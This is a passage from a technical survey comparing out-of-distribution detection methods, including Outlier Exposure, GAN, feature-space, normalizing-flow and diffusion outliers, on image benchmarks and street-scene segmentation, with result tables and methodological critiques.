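The later test closest to the road study comes from Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023). In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, they used three networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes mostly from German cities. The networks assign each pixel of a scene to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person. For each class, the group fitted a Gaussian to a network's outputs for the training pixels it had labelled correctly. They then scored each new pixel by its Mahalanobis distance to the Gaussian for its predicted class, almost exactly as in the chi-square score for road objects.

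This experiment tested whether the distance could identify mislabelled pixels. As an example safety requirement, the networks also had to keep their risk (1 minus the overlap between predicted and true regions) at or below 15% while labelling at least half of the pixels. The ranges in the table cover the three networks.

| Test images | AUROC | Pixels accepted at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 88–89% | 98–99% |
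| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 72–79% | 46–93% |
| A2D2, southern Germany | 61–69% | 0.01–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 61–73% | 0.06–0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 54–69% | 0.01–0.2% |

The distance worked well in new cities recorded with the same cameras. On American and Israeli streets, no network met the requirement. To reach 15% risk there, the detector had to discard more than 99% of the pixels. The classes were the same everywhere, so these errors came from different cameras, places and labelling rules rather than from unknown objects. Some may only reflect disagreements about labels.

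The results are also a best case, since Henriksson and colleagues spaced 60 thresholds over the range of distances in each image, which they say would be infeasible in a moving vehicle. Even so, tightening the threshold sometimes increased the risk, because the detector rejected correctly labelled pixels before mislabelled ones.

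## Synthetic and real training outliers compared

Nitsch and colleagues compared GAN training with ordinary training, but not with training on real outliers. Collecting real outliers may be practical even though nobody knows in advance what a road camera will record, because the two may not have to match. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained classifiers to be unsure about a large, mixed set of real images and found that they also became better at detecting quite different outliers.

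### Outlier Exposure

For classifiers, the method uses the confidence loss of Lee and colleagues, with the penalty weight written as λ instead of β. It differs from their method only in the source of the outliers. Hendrycks's group took them from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel web images, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They then fine-tuned a trained classifier for ten epochs with λ = 0.5.

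They tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on eight other outlier sets: three kinds of artificial pattern, textures, house numbers, two sets of scenes, and CIFAR-100. On average, FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5% and AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. The error rate on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, going from 5.16% to 5.27%. FPR95 here treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so it measures how often familiar images are wrongly flagged and isn't comparable with most of the earlier figures.

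The averages hide large differences between test sets.

| Training data | Test outliers | FPR95, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 28.8%, 4.8% | 91.8%, 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 scenes | 47.5%, 17.3% | 87.8%, 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5%, 28.0% | 87.9%, 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9%, 62.1% | 75.4%, 75.7% |
| Places365 scenes | 69 other kinds of scene | 87.3%, 87.5% | 61.5%, 63.1% |

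In the last two rows, where the outliers closely resemble the training data, Outlier Exposure had almost no effect. Even the gain on CIFAR-100 may be overstated. Both CIFAR sets are subsets of the Tiny Images collection, which supplied the training outliers. The group removed the individual CIFAR pictures from that collection but not whole classes, so other pictures of CIFAR-100's apples and bottles probably remained.

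The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. When the group used CIFAR-100 classes as the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, average AUPR-out was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Cutting the Tiny Images outliers to 50,000 pictures made almost no difference. When the outliers were training images distorted with noise, the easiest synthetic kind to make, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

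In another experiment, giving more weight to the training outliers that were hardest for the classifier improved detection of the hardest test outliers but slightly worsened detection of simple noise. Learning to reject outliers near the data therefore doesn't automatically teach a classifier to reject distant ones, although the boundary GAN depends on this generalization.

### The direct comparison with a GAN

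Hendrycks and colleagues also ran the public code of Lee's group on a 40-layer Wide ResNet, a much stronger network than the original VGG-13. They compared a classifier with ordinary training, one trained alongside the boundary GAN, and a copy of the second fine-tuned on real outliers. All three used the maximum softmax probability as the score. The figures are averages over all the test outlier sets for each CIFAR dataset.

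| Training data | Measure | Ordinary training | GAN | GAN, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 (OOD positive) | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUPR-out | 51.1% | 59.0% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 (OOD positive) | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUPR-out | 27.4% | 33.0% | 44.7% |

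Training on GAN samples improved detection of real outliers only slightly, raising AUROC by about two points on each dataset. Training on real outliers raised it by another eight or nine. On CIFAR-10, GAN training made FPR95 five points worse. FPR95 is measured at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers, including some that look very familiar, so GAN training may have helped with typical outliers and hurt with the most deceptive ones.

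The comparison uses the same architecture, score and test sets throughout. In the GAN's original tests, Lee's group tuned it separately for each kind of outlier, which gave it an advantage. This comparison removes that advantage by using one network, with the code's default settings, on every test set.

But it leaves several things uncontrolled:

- **Extra training.** The last classifier had ordinary labels, GAN samples and then additional passes with real outliers. Nobody gave the GAN-trained network the same number of additional passes without real outliers.
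- **No version with real outliers alone.** In the main experiment, a narrower network without any GAN training had an FPR95 of 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on CIFAR-100 after Outlier Exposure. Both figures are better than those in the last column, so the GAN stage was probably unnecessary, but the networks differ.
- **Default settings.** Lee's group developed its GAN with other networks, and GANs are sensitive to their settings. A fair tuning procedure that used no test outliers might have produced a better generator.
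- **Outside information.** The web pictures contain thousands of kinds of object. The GAN saw only CIFAR images.

The last difference is inherent in the choice between the two methods. The result is a strong reason to use a large and varied collection of real images when one is available, but it doesn't show how well a better GAN could do without one.

### Text

Hendrycks's group left text out of the GAN comparison because the GAN design couldn't generate text reliably. With real outliers, text classifiers improved about as much as image classifiers did. The group fine-tuned them on sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on other sources, such as product reviews, emails and image captions. Average AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7% for a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics, and from 82.1% to 99.3% for one that sorts questions into 50 types.

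The results for a classifier of film reviews warrant more caution. Its average AUROC rose from 61.6% to 89.3%, but one of the test outlier sets was IMDB, another collection of film reviews, on which AUROC rose from 54.3% to 85.9%. The classifier recognises positive and negative sentiment, which IMDB reviews also have, so they are hardly OOD by the definition Zhang and colleagues use, and the classifier learned to reject texts it might have labelled correctly.

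Detection also improved considerably for text when the group edited the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the classifier's own data. Without this step, a network may rely on an easy cue, such as formatting, and learn nothing about content. A text generator would have to avoid regular flaws in its output, since they would be cues of the same kind.

### GAN images as tests and as training outliers

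The opposite result to the one on CIFAR comes from a GAN that its designers built mainly for testing. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted images that look like the training data but belong to none of its classes. Their generator minimises

$$\log(1 - D(G(z))) + \lambda_p L_{\text{perceptual}} - \lambda_s \, \mathrm{MI}.$$

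The perceptual loss measures how far a generated image is from real ones in the features of a pretrained network. Mutual information (MI) measures how much an ensemble of classifiers disagrees about the image. It equals the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

Disagreement between classifiers separates two cases that have the same average prediction. If two classifiers both give a picture 50% for "car" and 50% for "truck", the MI is zero and the picture is ambiguous. If one gives 98% for "car" and the other gives 98% for "truck", the average is still 50% each, but the MI is 0.60 and the picture is probably unlike anything in the training data. The boundary GAN's uniformity penalty can't distinguish these cases because it uses only one classifier.

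The group then discards images with very low MI, which may show a known class, and images with very high MI, which may be too strange. The remaining ImageNet images consist of patches of familiar objects in the wrong arrangement.

In the version published in 2023, Mukhoti and colleagues tested six networks on these GAN images and on four sets of real outliers. A large vision transformer using the softmax score had an AUROC of 82.6% on the GAN images, 93.3% on varied photographs from OpenImage-O and 95.8% on textures. Only Species, a set of photographs of unfamiliar organisms, was harder, at 64.1%. The paper claims that Species was the only harder set for every network, but ResNet-50 with softmax also did slightly worse on ImageNet-O (52.8%) than on the GAN images (53.4%).

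The group also suggests that GAN images could replace real outliers in comparisons between detectors, because the detectors' ranking stays the same. This is true on ImageNet. For each of the six networks, ranking the scores by published AUROC gives the same order on the GAN images as on each of the four real sets. But the real sets therefore also agree with one another, so almost any reasonable outlier set would have given that order. Most of the scores tested come from a single network's logits, and the rest average several networks or use the Mahalanobis distance. Among the roughly 40 methods that Zhang's group compared, rankings often changed from one dataset to the next. A GAN test set would also be circular for a classifier trained on the same GAN's images.

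The 2022 version includes an experiment on that kind of training. The researchers trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with the confidence loss, using either real images or their GAN images as outliers. The table gives AUROC on two real test sets for a 28-layer Wide ResNet.

| Training outliers | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| SVHN | not a fair test | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 83.0% |
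| GAN images | 87.2% | 85.6% |

Here generated outliers beat real ones, but accuracy on familiar images was about half a point lower. The ranking was the same for a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet. This doesn't contradict the comparison by Hendrycks's group, which also found that CIFAR-10 images hardly help a CIFAR-100 classifier. SVHN and CIFAR-10 contain only ten classes each, and neither study compared these GAN images with a large and varied real collection.

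Real outliers may also have influenced the GAN images. The standard form of the perceptual loss uses a network pretrained on ImageNet, the source of Tiny ImageNet. The generator therefore had some indirect information about the kind of photographs in that test, though this is a weaker explanation for the gain on house numbers.

### OpenGAN: the discriminator as detector

So far the GAN has supplied training data for a classifier. Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, leave the classifier unchanged and use the GAN's discriminator as the detector. It takes the features that the classifier computes just before its logits, not the image itself, and estimates the probability that they come from a known class. The generator produces artificial feature vectors, which are much easier to produce than images. The two networks play the game

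$$\max_D \min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{real outliers}}[\log(1 - D(x))] + \lambda_G \, \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

When λ_o = 0, the loss includes no real outliers and the method is an ordinary GAN trained on features. Kong and Ramanan call this version OpenGAN-0.

An ordinary GAN's discriminator may be good at recognising real outliers at some point during training. Against a perfect generator it would output one half everywhere, which would make it a poor detector, but real training never gets that far. The difficulty is choosing the right checkpoint, or saved version of the network. Kong and Ramanan tried the last checkpoint and the one with the lowest training error, and neither worked. Across checkpoints, how well the discriminator separated generated features from real ones did not correlate with how well it separated unknown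 classes from known ones. Generated data therefore couldn't identify the right checkpoint, so they chose it by its performance on a validation set of real outliers.

On the usual open-set splits, OpenGAN-0 had an AUROC of 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and 90.7% on Tiny ImageNet, higher than the 93.6% and 83.0% that Vaze and colleagues later got from a well-trained ordinary classifier. But Kong and Ramanan appear to have used the same validation images to choose each checkpoint and to report its score. This inflates the reported score more, the more the checkpoints' scores vary. If 50 checkpoints had independent scores with a standard deviation of 3 points around the same average, the best would beat that average by nearly 7 points through luck alone.

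Their next experiment is more convincing because it separates the outliers used for selection from those in the test. The known classes are the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and the outliers come from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes. Each detector uses one of these outlier sets in training or selection and is tested on the others. The averages below leave out cases where the same set was used for both.

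| Detector | Use of real outliers | Average AUROC on other outlier sets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN-0 on features | choosing the checkpoint | 98.0% |
| OpenGAN on features | training | 98.0% |
| Known-or-unknown classifier on features | training | 89.3% |
| Known-or-unknown classifier on pixels | training | 51.2% |

A detector trained on one kind of real outlier often failed on another, especially when it operated on pixels. Training on generated features largely fixed this, and adding real outliers didn't help further. One set of real outliers was enough to choose a checkpoint that worked on the others. But all four outlier sets differ from Tiny ImageNet in source as well as in classes, so the experiment doesn't test detection of unseen classes from the same source.

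The last experiment compares synthetic and real training outliers on Cityscapes street scenes. Kong and Ramanan used a network that labels every pixel, and treated objects outside its 19 classes, such as strollers, as unknown. OpenGAN-0 had an AUROC of 70.9%, slightly below the 72.1% of maximum softmax, even though it had real outliers from ten images for model selection. A detector trained on real unknown pixels reached 86.1%, and adding generated features raised this to 88.5%. In this test, generated outliers were a useful supplement to real ones but not an adequate substitute.

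### Where real outliers enter

OpenGAN-0 trains without real outliers but still depends on them. Several of the methods described earlier have a similar dependence, though its consequences vary by method.

Lee's group chose its settings using 1,000 images from each test outlier set. The search covered 21 values of the penalty weight β, two batch sizes and three learning rates, or 126 combinations. Ordinary training has no β, so it has only six combinations. If all combinations were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 126 would exceed the average by about 7.8 points and the best of six by about 3.8, and the 4-point difference would look like a benefit of the GAN.

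The range of β also includes zero, which switches the penalty off. If GAN samples made detection worse for some kind of outlier, the search could effectively return to ordinary training. A method tuned this way should seldom do worse than its baseline, so the improvement in all six of the group's main tests is less impressive than it looks. With fixed settings, detection can get worse, as it did when Hendrycks's group found a rise in FPR95 on CIFAR-10.

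Lee and colleagues add that "the best test result is reported for each method". If this means that they chose among epochs or repeated runs by test score, it inflates every method's results, including the baseline's. The tuning also undermines any estimate of how much the method would help with a kind of outlier that nobody anticipated. But none of this makes the weights depend on real outliers, and luck in the search can hardly explain the jump from 46.3% to 98.9% on LSUN scenes for the house-number classifier.

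The Waterloo group tuned its autoencoder method on one outlier dataset per task, so the score on that dataset is optimistic. The scores on the other outlier sets are still fair tests of transfer from one kind of outlier to another, but they do not show that the method works without real outliers to tune on. The failure on unseen digits is also still a valid result, since tuning on real outliers would be more likely to hide such a failure than to cause it.

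For road objects, Nitsch and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated the test scores of familiar objects from those of outliers. This choice affects their detection accuracy and their examples of accepted and rejected pictures, such as the carriage and the beer bike. A deployed system would have to set its threshold beforehand and might decide these cases differently. The AUPR figures depend only on the ranking of the inputs, so the threshold doesn't affect them.

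Conversely, Outlier Exposure trains on real outliers, but Hendrycks's group chose λ using artificial ones: uniform noise, averages of two training images, and training images with shuffled patches, speckles or altered colours. These can be made from any training set. The GAN methods could also use them for tuning, which would make the claim that they need no real outliers much stronger.

### Rankings on near and far outliers

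Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest independent comparison of these approaches. They chose settings and checkpoints using validation outliers from classes that aren't in the test, and trained each network three times. For Outlier Exposure, they replaced the Tiny Images collection with ImageNet photographs, also from classes outside the test. The table gives AUROC for 18-layer networks, with near outliers before far ones. The energy score is computed post hoc as the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. VOS trains the classifier with synthetic outliers drawn in its feature space.

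| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0%, 90.7% | 80.3%, 77.8% | 83.3%, 90.1% |
| Energy score | 87.6%, 91.2% | 80.9%, 79.8% | 82.5%, 90.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2%, 89.7% | 58.7%, 69.4% | 61.9%, 74.7% |
| OpenGAN | 53.7%, 54.6% | 66.0%, 67.9% | 59.8%, 73.2% |
| VOS | 87.7%, 90.8% | 80.9%, 81.3% | 82.5%, 91.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8%, 96.0% | 88.3%, 81.4% | 84.8%, 89.0% |

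OpenGAN did far worse than in its own paper. On CIFAR-10 it performed close to chance, and its AUROC on far outliers had a standard deviation of 15.5 points over the three runs. Zhang's group lists it among the methods whose designers chose settings using test samples, and selecting a checkpoint using other classes may not find a good one. That explanation fits the sensitivity Kong and Ramanan described, but not their finding that one outlier set was enough to select a checkpoint for the others. A problem in adapting the method to the benchmark could also explain some of the gap.

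VOS builds on the energy score, so its natural baseline is the energy score of an ordinary classifier. On near outliers, their scores differed by about 0.1 points or less on all three datasets. On far outliers, VOS gained 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and almost nothing on the other two datasets. NPOS, a related method, had one of the highest far scores on the ImageNet subset, at 94.5%, but its near score of 79.4% was below that of maximum softmax. UQGAN and ARPL showed the same pattern, with their generated samples helping most on house numbers and least on unseen classes.

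Training on real outliers (Outlier Exposure) improved detection of near outliers on every dataset, by 7 to 8 points over softmax on the CIFAR sets but by only 1.5 on the ImageNet subset. On the subset's far outliers, it was about a point worse than softmax. Its advantage on the CIFAR sets may be partly due to a shared source, because the training outliers and one of the two near test sets, Tiny ImageNet, both come from ImageNet. Zhang's group didn't test Outlier Exposure on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet because it is hard to find photographs that overlap with neither the known classes nor the test data.

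On CIFAR-10, some methods that train without outliers came close to Outlier Exposure. LogitNorm, which trains a classifier on logits rescaled to a fixed length, had an AUROC of 92.3% on near outliers, 2.5 points below Outlier Exposure, and 96.7% on far ones, slightly above it. As in open-set recognition, this change to ordinary training worked better than VOS's synthetic outliers.

Newer methods have better reported results, but their own designers ran the comparisons. *BootOOD* (2025) reports leading or highly competitive scores for its synthetic outliers on both near and far sets. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) had the best results on far outliers for ImageNet, while methods from Zhang's benchmark were typically stronger on near ones. The paper attributes the gap on near outliers to training data, since those methods used more than 1.2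 million images and its own used 50,000. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) reports that ASH, a post hoc method that alters a network's activations, detected textures better than its own method did with a CIFAR-100 classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) found that an extra class trained on diffusion-made objects transferred to real ones.

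## Synthetic outliers from feature space, normalizing flows and diffusion models

Several methods train on synthetic outliers but generate them without a GAN. VOS and NPOS, which had mixed results on the benchmark by Zhang's group, generate feature vectors instead of images, as does the newer GCOS. NFlowJS generates image patches with a normalizing flow, a network that can also calculate how probable an image is. SynOE-OD uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on pictures from the web, to paint unfamiliar objects into street scenes.

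### Sampling the tails of a Gaussian

Generators for images are hard to train because images have so many dimensions. *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead generates the much shorter feature vectors that a network computes just before its logits. VOS models the features of each class k as a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance Σ shared by all classes. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues uses the same model but fits the Gaussians once, after training, while VOS keeps refitting them during training, using the latest 1,000 examples of each class.

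A virtual outlier v for class k is a draw from this Gaussian that has a very low density:

$$v \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma), \qquad \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{m/2}|\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(v-\mu_k)^T\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_k)\right) < \epsilon,$$

where m is the number of features. Suitable values of ε can be extremely small, so the group doesn't set it directly. It draws 10,000 vectors for each class and keeps the least likely one, which is the one with the largest Mahalanobis distance from the mean.

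How unusual that vector is depends on the number of features. With two features, the farthest of 10,000 draws is typically at a distance of about 4.4 from the mean, compared with 1.2 for an average draw. With 1,000 features, the distances are about 34.3 and 31.6, because nearly all draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie at a similar distance from the mean. If the Gaussian fits, the virtual outliers are then less than 10% farther out than ordinary objects.

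VOS trains the network to separate familiar objects from virtual outliers by their energy,

$$E = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k},$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for class k. This is the energy score with its sign reversed, so it falls as the logits rise. A small extra network converts the energy into a probability p that the object is familiar, and training adds the loss $-\log p(x) - \log(1 - p(v))$ for a familiar object x and an outlier v. The confidence loss evens out an outlier's class probabilities, while this loss mainly lowers its logits.

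A virtual outlier enters the network just before the last layer, so the earlier layers never process it. If those layers compute the same features for a deer as for a car, virtual outliers cannot help the network tell the two apart.

### VOS compared with GAN outliers

Du's group tested VOS on object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and classify it. The detectors learned either 20 everyday classes from PASCAL VOC or 10 road classes from BDD100K. The test outliers were everyday photographs from COCO, which the group had checked by hand to make sure none showed a known class.

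| Method | PASCAL VOC: FPR95 | PASCAL VOC: AUROC | BDD100K: FPR95 | BDD100K: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 71.0% | 83.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| Energy score | 56.9% | 83.7% | 60.1% | 77.5% |
| Boundary GAN | 60.9% | 83.7% | 57.0% | 78.8% |
| VOS | 47.5% | 88.7% | 44.3% | 86.9% |

VOS clearly beat the boundary GAN on both datasets. On PASCAL VOC, it came within 1.5 points of the 90.2% AUROC of a detector trained on real outliers. But the fitted Gaussians account for only part of the gain. With plain Gaussian noise as the virtual outliers, AUROC was 86.0%, almost halfway between the AUROCs of the energy score and VOS. Adding noise to the features of real objects instead gave only 68.0%.

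The comparison may also involve two different losses. Du and colleagues say they trained the detector with the same loss for every kind of outlier, but they also describe pushing predictions on GAN samples towards the uniform distribution, as in the original GAN method.

On CIFAR-10, the GAN's result depended heavily on the network. Its AUROC was 89.6% with a Wide ResNet and 54.1% with a DenseNet, compared with 94.1% and 95.3% for VOS. The DenseNet figure is close to guessing, so the GAN probably failed to train properly there. This supports the complaint that GANs are unstable, but it is weak evidence about how useful a working GAN's samples are.

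### Outliers without a fitted distribution

A single Gaussian can describe a class badly. Suppose a feature has values around −3 for cars seen from the side and around 3 for cars seen from the front, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. A Gaussian fitted to all the cars has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3. VOS would place its outliers near −12 and 12, far beyond both groups, and never in the empty gap around 0, where the fitted density is highest.

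Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, avoid fitting a distribution. Their method, NPOS, uses distances between training examples instead:

1. **Find the boundary.** Scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data. The vectors with the largest distances count as boundary examples.
2. **Add noise.** Draw several candidates from a small Gaussian centred on each boundary example.
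3. **Filter.** From each group of candidates, keep the one farthest from its own k-th nearest neighbour in the training data.

In the car example, if we leave out the scaling, the boundary examples would lie near −4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5, so some outliers could fall in the gap.

In its theoretical form, NPOS accepts a candidate only if the estimated density at that point is below a fixed threshold, but the practical version keeps the best candidate from each group, even if the whole group lies among the training data. *OVOR* (2024), which applies NPOS to classifiers that learn new classes over time, warns that some of the generated outliers fall among the training samples.

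Tao's group tested NPOS on 100 ImageNet classes, starting from CLIP, a large network already trained on images and captions. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later compared the same methods on ordinary residual networks. The table gives average FPR95 over four outlier sets for the ImageNet classes and six for CIFAR-100.

| Method | 100 ImageNet classes, CLIP | 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 |
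|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 41.9% | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Energy score | 19.3% | 59.9% | 69.4% |
| VOS | 19.2% | 57.9% | 80.5% |
| NPOS | 5.8% | 36.1% | 45.8% |

NPOS had the best result in all three columns. VOS performed about as well as the energy score on the ImageNet classes and worse than plain softmax on CIFAR-100. These VOS results are consistent with the small gains Zhang's group had measured.

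The outliers may not explain most of NPOS's advantage, because NPOS also adds a loss that pulls the features of each known class tightly around a common point. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, CIDER, which also makes classes compact but uses no outliers, had an FPR95 of 50.7% on CIFAR-100, not far behind NPOS. On CIFAR-10, CIDER was slightly better, at 16.2% compared with 18.7% for NPOS. NPOS had a larger lead on the ImageNet classes, where CIDER had 48.0%.

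Ye's group took outliers from the training images themselves instead of generating them. A convolutional network computes a feature vector for each location in an image, then averages these vectors. The group applies the classifier to each location separately and treats a location as background if the correct class gets a probability below 1% (10% for CIFAR-10). Further training then shortens the background vectors, so that the network responds less strongly to branches or grass. This reduced FPR95 to 34.8% on CIFAR-100 and 31.8% on the ImageNet classes, lower than NPOS on both.

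### Controlling how hard the outliers are

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* proposes GCOS, which explicitly sets how unusual the outliers are:

1. **Choose a direction.** Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the features of a class vary most and least. GCOS sets aside the main directions, which together account for about 90% of the variance, and uses the remaining ones.
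2. **Choose a range of distances.** On familiar images held back from training, find the Mahalanobis distances that include 95% and 99% of the images.
3. **Place the outlier.** Start at the class mean and move along a low-variance direction to a random point between the two distances.

Suppose a class has two features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. For a perfect Gaussian, the two distances are 2.45 and 3.03. GCOS uses only the second feature, so its outliers lie between 0.49 and 0.61 from the mean. Familiar images often lie much farther from the mean along the first feature. Between 1% and 5% of familiar images are as unusual as these outliers, compared with roughly one in 10,000 for VOS.

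GCOS takes its percentiles from real images, so it doesn't rely on a Gaussian to decide what counts as unusual. But it still describes each class with one mean and one covariance. If a class has two clumps, the mean lies in the gap between them, and GCOS starts every outlier from that mean.

The paper tests GCOS on outliers from the same field as the training data. It compares GCOS with two methods that generate outliers using diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise. Dream-OOD (2023) perturbs the representation that guides the model, so that the generated images fall near the edge of a class. NCIS (2024) models the shape of each class with a normalizing flow before choosing where to sample. The table gives AUROC, computed from the energy score for the network trained without outliers.

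| Outliers in training | Digits in swapped colours | Unseen dog breeds | Defective products | Other eye diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 69.7% |
| VOS | 94.7% | 99.3% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 73.4% |
| NCIS | 96.7% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 75.3% |
| GCOS | 99.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 79.2% |

GCOS has the highest average, and its lead on eye diseases is the most meaningful. A digit in a new colour still has a correct label, so it isn't OOD in the sense Zhang and colleagues use. On dog breeds, the FPR95 figures for these five methods are all multiples of 5%, which suggests the test included only 20 unfamiliar dogs. The difference between GCOS at 0% and VOS at 5% would then be one dog.

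The printed loss also uses the energy with the wrong sign, which would train the network to treat outliers as familiar. This may be only an error in the text. But when the researchers converted the same dog-breed network's scores into p-values, AUROC fell to 2.4%. They suggest that the set of held-out images was too small. That could explain an AUROC near 50%, but 2.4% means that the detector ranked almost every pair in the wrong order.

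### What a normalizing flow adds

A network trained on features can't learn to notice details that its earlier layers ignore, so there is still a reason to generate images. Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data*, do this with a normalizing flow. Like a GAN's generator, a flow turns a noise vector z into an image x, but every step is reversible. Each image therefore corresponds to exactly one noise vector of the same size, and the density of the image is

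$$p(x) = p(z)\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant corrects for how much the flow stretches or compresses space. For example, if a flow for a single pixel value computes x = 5 + 2z, then x = 9 corresponds to z = 2, where standard normal noise has a density of 0.054. The flow stretches distances by a factor of 2, so the density at x = 9 is half of that, or 0.027.

Because this density is available, a flow can train directly on −ln p(x) for real images, without a discriminator. This loss discourages the flow from leaving out any part of the training data. Suppose that half of all training patches show road and half show sky. In the ideal GAN game, a generator that never produces sky increases its loss by only 0.43, and no omission can increase it by more than 2 ln 2, or 1.39. For a flow, the loss grows without limit as the density it assigns to sky patches approaches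 zero.

Grcić's group concludes that a flow's outliers enclose the training data better than a GAN's. The argument is incomplete, because the loss rewards covering the data and not the space around it. A flow of limited capacity that has to cover all the data will probably spread some density beyond it, but not necessarily on every side.

### NFlowJS on road scenes

The group's method, NFlowJS, trains a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. At each step, the flow generates a rectangular patch between 16 and 216 pixels wide, which covers a random part of the scene. The network learns the correct labels for the remaining pixels and a uniform prediction for the patch. The flow minimises

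$$-\ln p(x_c) + \lambda \sum_{\text{patch pixels}} \mathrm{JS}(U, P_\theta),$$

where $x_c$ is the real patch that the generated one covers and λ is 0.03. The likelihood term keeps the patches close to real scenes, and the other term moves them towards images on which the network is unsure.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which replaces the KL(U‖P) of the boundary GAN. For the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), KL is 1.98 and JS is 0.28. For (0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001), KL rises to 5.04 but JS only to 0.32. The milder penalty matters because a flow also generates patches that look just like road, for which a confident prediction of "road" is correct. KL would penalize that prediction heavily, which could lower the network's confidence on real roads. In a validation test with large unfamiliar objects, changing the training loss from KL to JS raised average precision from 57.5% to 63.0%.

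The next table compares NFlowJS with maximum softmax and with SynBoost, which trains on real outliers and compares each scene with a reconstruction of it. The first number is average precision, an estimate of AUPR-out. The second is FPR95, defined here as the share of familiar pixels that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Test set | Maximum softmax | SynBoost | NFlowJS |
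|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyTrack: large objects, such as a leopard on a dirt road | 28.0%, 72.1% | 56.4%, 61.9% | 56.9%, 34.7% |
| ObstacleTrack: small objects on many road surfaces | 15.7%, 16.6% | 71.3%, 3.2% | 85.5%, 0.4% |
| LostAndFound: boxes, toys and car parts | 30.1%, 33.2% | 81.7%, 4.6% | 89.3%, 0.7% |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound: a subset of the same data | 1.8%, 44.9% | 43.2%, 15.8% | 39.4%, 9.0% |
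| Fishyscapes Static: objects inserted digitally | 12.9%, 39.8% | 72.6%, 18.8% | 52.1%, 15.4% |

These are large gains on real objects that were absent from the network's training data. NFlowJS is also fast enough for use in a vehicle, because it doesn't need the flow after training. The detector adds 7.8 milliseconds to the 46.5 milliseconds it takes to label a scene. But the methods in the table use different networks, so the synthetic patches don't explain every difference in the results.

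In a smaller experiment, the group compared sources of outliers more directly by training its own network with patches from a GAN, patches from a normalizing flow, and VOS-style feature vectors.

| Source of outliers | Large objects: precision, FPR95 | Small obstacles: precision, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian features, as in VOS | 56.7%, 28.0% | 81.8%, 3.9% |
| GAN patches | 56.1%, 26.1% | 80.8%, 3.6% |
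| Flow patches | 61.4%, 21.7% | 94.9%, 0.1% |

The flow did best on both tests, and the other two were almost equal. This is the clearest evidence that the GAN itself limits the boundary method. But the flow's lead on large objects depends on the training schedule. When Grcić and colleagues trained the flow and the network together without first training the network on the known classes, precision on large objects was 56.9%, no better than with the other sources. An older type of flow also gave worse results.

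### Painting unfamiliar objects into street scenes

The flow's patches look like abstract textures. A diffusion model can add a recognisable object, such as a penguin, to a road scene, which makes it possible to train an object detector to find such objects.

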